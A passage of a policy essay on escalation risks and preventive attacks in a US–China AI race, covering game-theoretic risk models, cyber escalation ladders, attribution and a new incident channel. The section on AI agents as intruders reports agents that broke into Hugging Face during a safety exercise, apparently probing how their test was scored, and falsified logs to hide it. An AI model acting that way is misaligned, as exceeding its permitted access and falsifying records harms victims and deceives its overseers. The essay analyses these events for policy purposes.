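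Powell turned this idea into formal models in which states take turns either giving way or adding to the shared risk of war. In a simple version, a state gains 10 if its rival gives way, gains nothing if it gives way itself, and loses 100 in a war. Even if its rival were certain to give way as long as war was avoided, the state would accept a total risk of no more than 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If each step carries a 3 per cent risk of war, that allows three steps. A state that valued victory at 50 would accept a total risk of 33 per cent, or 13 steps. If both states knew these limits, the less determined one would give way at once, but both continue because neither knows how far the other will go.

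Small risks add up over a long crisis. Ten steps with a 3 per cent risk each carry a total risk of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. The first state would never accept all ten at once, because it would lose 19 on average even if victory were certain at the end. But it decides one step at a time, and the risks it has already survived don't affect the next decision. The next step is worthwhile whenever the state sees at least a 31 per cent chance that its rival will then give way. If it sees that chance at every step, it could take all ten.

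In later work, Powell models states that choose how much force to use. More force improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of escalation. Destroying a data centre would usually set a rival back further than corrupting a file, but it would also make escalation more likely.

Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, assumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. His view is compatible with Schelling's if an accident only presents leaders with a choice they would otherwise have avoided. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. President Kennedy decided not to retaliate, but another president might have decided differently. The 3 per cent in the example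 can represent the chance that a step leads to such an event and a leader then responds with war.

### From espionage to a wider war

The MAIM proposal describes a planned escalation ladder, but states could also escalate through similar steps without planning to. The table shows a possible sequence.

| Step | What the target knows | What it may do | What could stop the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
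| Espionage | Often nothing | Close the gap in its security and spy in return | Both sides treat spying as normal |
| Covert sabotage | That its training runs are failing, perhaps not why | Restore an older copy and look for intruders | The target blames a fault or keeps quiet |
| Open cyberattack | That someone attacked, and probably who | Attack the rival's networks or put forces on alert | Nobody dies and repairs are quick |
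| Strike on a data centre | Who attacked, but not whether more strikes will follow | Strike the rival's bases or data centres | The attacker stops and says that its aim was limited |
| Wider war | That its armed forces are under attack | Use most of its forces and make nuclear threats | Fear of nuclear war |

The target may misjudge an intrusion because spies and saboteurs need the same access. If a laboratory finds an intruder in the network that controls its training runs, it cannot easily tell whether he came to copy the model or to ruin it. A strike on a data centre could lead to a more dangerous misjudgment. To prevent a second strike, the target might attack the airfields, radars and command posts that would support it. The attacker may need some of these to protect its nuclear forces, and could conclude that it was about to lose those forces.

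Escalation can still stop after one nuclear power has bombed another. In February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan. Pakistan responded with air strikes the next day and shot down an Indian plane, but it returned the captured pilot within days and the fighting subsided. Both governments could claim success, which might be harder for a state that had lost its best chance of keeping up in AI.

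Repeated incidents can make war a serious danger even if most stop escalating early. In a hypothetical case, espionage leads to sabotage 50 per cent of the time, sabotage to an open cyberattack 20 per cent of the time, the cyberattack to a missile strike 10 per cent of the time, and the strike to a wider war 30 per cent of the time. One espionage campaign then has a 0.3 per cent chance of ending in war, but the chance that at least one of 50 independent campaigns does so is 14 per cent.

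### Do cyberattacks lead to war?

The historical evidence about the middle of the escalation ladder is fairly reassuring. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) collected data on cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of active rivals had engaged in cyber conflict, and the incidents were limited in scale and frequency. They interpret this as restraint. The data could not include attacks that nobody discovered or that victims kept secret, so some covert retaliation may also be missing.

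Survey experiments suggest that the public reacts less strongly to a cyberattack than to a bomb. Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider's *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) found that Americans were less supportive of retaliating with force against a cyberattack than against other kinds of attack with comparable effects. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed invented television reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people. Sabotage of a training run would probably kill nobody, so public anger might not push a government to retaliate.

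War games provide evidence about how people behave when they play the part of leaders. In games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, players usually held back from cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game in which 580 players were split into teams, each leading a state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers varied whether a team had a secret way into the rival's nuclear command network and whether its own network had a weakness. Teams that feared for their own network did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though some handed launch authority to lower commanders or automated it. The researchers were more worried about teams with secret access, because confidence in that access encouraged aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

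Players in a game risk nothing, and the members of the public in the surveys were not making decisions for a government. But governments have also shown restraint. Iran did not use force in response to Stuxnet. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

An attack on an AI programme might be more dangerous than this record suggests. Most past victims could repair the damage and carry on, but a state in a close race may believe that losing six months means losing permanently. Leaders who expected a decisive strategic advantage would also value winning much more than they valued the targets of past cyberattacks. In the earlier example, raising the value of victory from 10 to 50 increased the number of steps a state would accept from three to 13.

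A long record of attacks without war also would not rule out a small risk. If each attack carried a 3 per cent risk of war, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of 100 attacks led to one. Frontier training runs have no such record, because no state is known to have attacked one.

### Protect, threaten, reassure

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. Threats are weakened most when the attacker can deny the attack.

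Protection, such as hardening and spare capacity, works even if the defender cannot identify the attacker. But the defender pays for most of it in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection is also a weak deterrent when attacks are cheap, since an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The defender could instead attack first to weaken the rival's ability to strike, but that might start the war the defender wanted to prevent.

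Threatening retaliation costs less for states that already have powerful armed forces. But a threat to punish sabotage deters only an attacker that expects the victim to identify it and respond. If the attacker gains 5 units from sabotage and would suffer 20 units of harm from retaliation, the chance of retaliation has to exceed 25 per cent to deter it. There is little doubt about who fired a missile, but a cyberattack can be harder to trace. If the attacker expected only a 10 per cent chance that the victim would trace a cyberattack and retaliate, the harm from retaliation would have to exceed 50 units, which might look out of proportion to the damage from the attack. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI industry may also be too weak. Mueller and two RAND colleagues suggest that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to eliminate its rival's more valuable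 one.

Governments can also misattribute an attack. When hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, they left clues in their software that pointed to North Korea. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A government that had retaliated based on the first clues would have punished the wrong country. During an AI race, a third state might imitate China's methods because it wanted to set back both leading programmes.

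Mueller notes that a precise red line makes a threat more believable but lets the rival safely approach the line, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on their threats. A red line against "deliberate sabotage" depends on proof of intent, which the victim of a deniable attack may not have. A rule against any intrusion into certain networks is easier to apply, but it would also require retaliation for an accidental one.

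Reassurance does not share this weakness, because a rival that no longer fears the outcome of the race has less reason to attack, even if it would not be caught. Mueller mentions joint development, technology exchanges and greater transparency as ways to reassure a rival. He compares a China facing decisive defeat in the race to Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because the alternative seemed unbearable. But reputations change slowly, and racing hard makes reassurance less convincing. Rewards work best if the giver can withdraw them after bad behaviour, but a state that sabotages its rival without being caught keeps them. Mueller therefore recommends better attribution, which helps the other measures without threatening anyone.

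### When the intruder is an AI agent

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) began entering other organisations' computers without anyone ordering them to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

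The Hugging Face attack took place between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026. METR, which investigated, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion from an American company's systems, and Washington could not have truthfully explained it for at least several days.

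A rival would normally look for signs of intent, such as the choice of target and attempts to hide. Concealment is much less informative when agents also falsify logs during accidental intrusions. Suppose that one in ten intrusions is deliberate and that 80 per cent of deliberate attackers hide their tracks. Concealment would raise the probability that an intrusion was deliberate from 10 to 82 per cent if 2 per cent of accidental intruders also hid their tracks, but to only 18 per cent if 40 per cent did.

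An investigator who still relied on the old figures would often mistake an accident for an attack. But a state could also direct an AI agent at a rival's laboratory and then claim that the agent had escaped during a test. Each genuine escape would make that excuse more plausible.

Once the victim has complained, a government's claim that the intrusion was an accident proves little, because a guilty government would say the same. A report made before the victim notices is more convincing. If 70 per cent of governments responsible for an accident would make such a report, but only 5 per cent of deliberate attackers would, the report would reduce the probability that the intrusion was deliberate from 18 per cent to under 2 per cent. After reporting it, the responsible government could stop the agents and hand over their original instructions. All this depends on developers quickly noticing what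 their agents are doing, which OpenAI did not do in July.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China had been considering an emergency channel for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI and changed the subject to export controls. That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

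On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials and left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two governments announced the alert channel after President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. The American text covers "SI incidents" and the Chinese text covers "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", but President Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to systems far beyond human ability.

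Before the summit, Bessent said that the two sides discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. But Arab48's *Washington and Beijing open a channel for "superintelligence" incidents* (2026) points out that the American announcement did not explain how the channel would work, who would run it or which incidents would count. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

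Experts who spoke to VOA differed on which incidents would warrant an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested sending one whenever an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would produce more alerts, including some about intrusions the victim had not yet noticed, which are the alerts that best show good faith. Each alert would also reveal something about the sender's AI and the receiver's defences. Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

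The channel could help most with accidents. A state that had sabotaged a training run would have no reason to report it, and might use the channel to mislead its victim. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump also favoured safeguards on "at least a minimal basis", but when journalists asked what that meant, he said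 he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Without a definition of "major", the understanding might not cover an automated cyberattack on a data centre.

Bessent had said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *The China–US AI dialogue begins* (2026) gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri's *China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next* (2026) proposed that the talks turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules could prevent some accidents, but they would also have to cover work before release,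 because the agents that entered Hugging Face were still being tested.

### Taiwan

Mueller points out that a war over Taiwan could lead to attacks on AI programmes even if neither side went to war over AI. Fighting on the island could also damage TSMC's chip factories, whether or not anyone targeted them.

The country attacked would have to guess the attacker's motive. If the United States disabled a Chinese data centre to slow an invasion, Chinese leaders might see a limited military operation or the start of a campaign to end their AI programme. If they believed it was the start of a campaign, they would see the stakes as 50 or more, rather than something like 10 as in the first example, and would accept greater risks. American leaders could misread a Chinese attack in the same way. Iran justified its strikes on Amazon's sites by pointing to the company's military work, and China and the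 United States could make the same claim about many of each other's data centres.

Cyberattacks might also discourage a war. In the same collection, Fearon observes that a commander whose systems fail may not know whether the enemy or a fault on his own side is responsible. If both sides worry about this, they should be less confident about operations as complex as an invasion across the Taiwan Strait. Fearon calls this a mild force for peace. It would disappear if one side's AI could find and remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other side's.

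At Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said his country did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That may lower the chance of a crisis, but it does not settle what the United States would do in one.

An accident during such a crisis would look much more suspicious than the same accident at a calmer time. If Chinese officials assumed that half of all intrusions were deliberate, finding falsified logs would make them 67 per cent sure that this one was too, compared with 18 per cent if they had assumed one in ten. An American warning through the new channel could lower that estimate, but only if someone in Beijing answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China declined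 the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

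## How likely is a preventive attack, and which side would strike?

An accident or a war over Taiwan could lead to unplanned attacks on AI programmes. A government might also attack deliberately because it feared its rival's future strength, and analysts disagree widely about how likely that is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme.

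### What would push a government to attack

Burdette and Demelash wrote their analysis for RAND. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which they think the pressure to attack depends:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power the government expects;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- how much those strategies would cost;
- whether the government thinks that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

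The first three match the terms in the earlier rule for when a strike is worthwhile. The fourth covers both war and the excessive demands a rival might make once it was stronger. It matters because a government that expects to fight anyway loses less by fighting early. Suppose a government would lose 2 units from a strike and 3 from a later war, which it thinks has a 50 per cent chance of happening. If the strike would prevent that war, its expected net loss from striking is only 0.5.

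The pressure to strike is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders might then gamble on war, but only if they believed that the shift in power was irrevocable, that the rival was committed to destroying them, that force could stop the shift, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war. If each belief has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance that leaders hold all four is about 6 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is 24 per cent.

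After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, so their judgment does not depend on doubting the technology. They define AGI broadly, as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a wide range of tasks. A few writers believe that AGI has already arrived, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If those writers are right, the arrival of AGI alone was not enough to provoke an attack.

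Burdette and three co-authors, including Mueller, reach a similar conclusion in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), which includes preventive war among the six. According to RAND's summary, a major war is unlikely because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit mistakes. Oversight guards better against accidents than against a war that leaders have chosen, so deterrence and leaders' caution would have to provide most of the restraint on preventive war.

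### Why a state that already has AGI might attack

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The final version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks. The more likely attacker is therefore the state that already has AGI and wants to stop its rival from catching up.

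The four variables suggest why the leader might be readier to act, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. Before anyone has AGI, a government has to guess whether it is achievable, who will build it first and how much it will matter. A state that has built AGI knows that it is achievable and has seen what it can do. Its AGI might also help it find and disable the rival's programme, or protect it against retaliation. And the leader loses its monopoly as soon as a second state succeeds, whereas a state that is behind can still hope to overtake its rival or steal its work.

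The table puts invented numbers on this comparison, using the earlier rule for when a strike is worthwhile.

| | State without AGI, trying to prevent a monopoly | State with AGI, trying to keep its monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the feared shift if it waits | 15% | 80% |
| Loss if the shift happens | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that a strike works | 40% | 80% |
| Cost of a strike | 2 | 1 |
| Average gain from striking | −1.4 | 2.2 |

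A state with AGI loses half as much if its rival also develops it as a state without AGI would, because it falls from dominance to equality rather than from equality to subjection. It still gains by attacking, because it is more certain of the danger and can strike more effectively while losing less.

Nuclear weapons could reverse this result. If Fearon is right that AGI would not overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the leader could not count on its losses from a strike being small. In the example, it would hold back if its expected losses from attacking, including the risk of retaliation, rose above 3.2. A large lead might also make an attack unnecessary. Patell and Guest mention that a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. A leader that expected this could let its rival reach AGI a year later and still stay far ahead.

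The leader may also have little time to act. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. With that lead, the first government to reach AGI would have six months to recognise what it had, decide on war and attack a rival programme that was nearly finished. Even if a longer monopoly is possible, it may never occur. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one state holds AGI alone for long enough to act, and a 10 per cent chance that it then attacks, the overall probability is 2 per cent. An attack by the leader can therefore be more likely than one by the other side and still be improbable.

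### Which country would be the attacker?

Burdette and Demelash's comparison implies that the United States would be the more likely attacker if it reached AGI first. Much of the American debate is about other cases. Patell and Guest study how the United States could avoid being attacked by adversaries that fear its lead. CNAS considers an American attack, but in a scenario where China is ahead. In a passage that TechRadar quotes, CNAS suggests that the United States could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems". Such sabotage would aim to prevent or break a monopoly, and Burdette and Demelash consider prevention the less likely motive for an attack.

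The United States could keep a promise not to threaten China's survival and still bomb a Chinese laboratory to preserve its own monopoly on frontier AI. China would therefore have to rely on American goodwill for as long as the monopoly lasted. To reassure China that it would not attack for this reason, the United States would have to promise to let China catch up, which is a much larger concession.

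The attacker might also be a third country. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading programme, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

### The case for expecting more danger

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly predict sabotage rather than open war, so their forecast is more compatible with a low probability of war than it first appears.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a government racing to build superintelligence for a decisive strategic advantage should also expect an attack. If superintelligence would give its owner that advantage, a state has a strong reason to build it first, but its rivals have just as strong a reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman would prefer that states not develop superintelligence at all. Their argument is hard to answer if both sides understand the stakes. It is weaker if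 the rival doubts that the advantage would be decisive, or fears nuclear retaliation more than losing the race.

The philosopher Leonard Dung and his co-authors raise both doubts in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They accept that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough. Their main exception is a visible intelligence explosion. They also think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

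| Question | Reasons to expect an attack | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| How large and fast is the shift? | A lead of months could become a strategic monopoly (Hendrycks and colleagues) | New ideas still have to pass through procurement and production (sceptics cited in *Triple Risk*) |
| Will leaders believe in it? | States that race for a decisive prize should expect rivals to see it too (Katzke and Futerman) | Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction (*Triple Risk*) |
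| Can an attack work? | Sabotage is relatively easy (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Dispersed, hardened data centres would make it harder (Burdette and Demelash) |
| Will fear of retaliation prevent it? | A state might accept the risk of nuclear war to save its sovereignty (Patell and Guest) | Nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression (*Six Ways*) |
| Are there better options? | A state that cannot disrupt or steal from its rivals may prefer war (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Espionage could make any lead short-lived (analysts cited in *Triple Risk*) |

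The disagreement about belief changes the conclusion most. In the earlier example, the state without AGI would gain 1.2 on average by striking if it put the chance of the feared shift at 80 per cent instead of 15. At 15 per cent, neither doubling the strike's chance of success nor halving its cost would be enough on its own to make striking worthwhile. The state with AGI would stop gaining from an attack if its estimate fell to 15 per cent, but not if its strike worked only half as often or cost twice as much. Belief matters most because it varies most in the example, which seems realistic. A government could go from ignoring superintelligence to fearing it within a year, but its submarines and its rival's data centres would change more slowly.

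Uncertainty falls between these extremes, and its effect is hard to predict. The abstract of a RAND paper, reposted in Argentina as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, suggests that uncertainty about AGI could increase pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

Belief matters less for sabotage. Even at its original estimate, the state without AGI would gain from trying to disrupt its rival's programme if the attempt had the same 40 per cent chance of success and a cost of less than 0.6.

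Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the RAND work that people who explain to political leaders how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely. But Dung and his co-authors point out that keeping leaders ignorant is also dangerous, because governments that are complacent about AI's power may underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Informing leaders about the limits of an attack as well as the power of the technology would avoid some of this difficulty, because a leader who is convinced that AGI is decisive has less reason to order a strike if they also believe it would gain only a few months.

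### Putting numbers on the danger

Few of these judgements come with a probability. The nearest figures are Delaney's personal estimates for the MAIM proposal. The first two together imply a 42 per cent chance that China would respond to a lone American bid for superintelligence with attacks that seriously delayed it.

Delaney's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, because it includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage. If one in twenty such campaigns led to a war, his estimate would imply only about a 2 per cent chance of war by this route. His figure also applies only when one country is on course to develop superintelligence alone. For comparison, states carried out preventive attacks in about 6 per cent of the peacetime cases in which a nuclear programme seemed close to success.

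*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who put the chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. More than half of the participants thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people on most tasks. This suggests that many researchers take a large and rapid shift seriously. The answers don't measure the likelihood of war, however, and the people who would order an attack may not share the researchers' expectations.

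### China's alternative to an attack

China could respond to an American lead by acting as a "fast follower" instead of attacking. It would let the United States pay to discover what works, then copy it and try to put it to better use. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content with this approach, and some evidence suggests it suits their present priorities. The introduction to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on LessWrong, reports that most experts do not think China is pursuing AGI. It describes the government's AI+ Action Plan of August 2025 as an industrial policy that prioritizes spreading AI through the economy and sets adoption targets.

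The translated article in the post comes from the Chinese military's newspaper, so at least some writers there take AGI's effect on war seriously. A plan for adopting AI in industry also does not rule out a secret programme, or a change of policy if Chinese leaders came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others.

Following makes more sense than striking if China can catch up quickly. Suppose that China loses 1 unit for each year it is behind, and that it values each year at 0.9 of the year before, so staying behind forever would mean a total loss of 10. If it can catch up after two years, it loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A strike that brought losses of 2 would then not be worthwhile, even if it were certain to prevent China from falling behind. If catching up takes three years, China loses about 2.7 and the same strike becomes worthwhile. The calculation assumes that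 the leader does not use those years to shut China out permanently.

Chinese state media present the use of force as madness. Global Times replied to the CNAS report by stressing that both countries are nuclear powers and that open cooperation on AI had become urgent. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could call any country's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat. The editorial is good evidence of how Beijing wants others to see an attack on its data centres, but weak evidence of what China would do if it were losing, because a government secretly planning sabotage would also have reason to publish it.

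A fast follower has less reason to attack, but it may become a target. If the United States had AGI and wanted to keep its monopoly, it would most fear a China that was copying American methods and closing the gap. Fast following is safest for both countries if the United States expects China to catch up and has decided it can accept the result.
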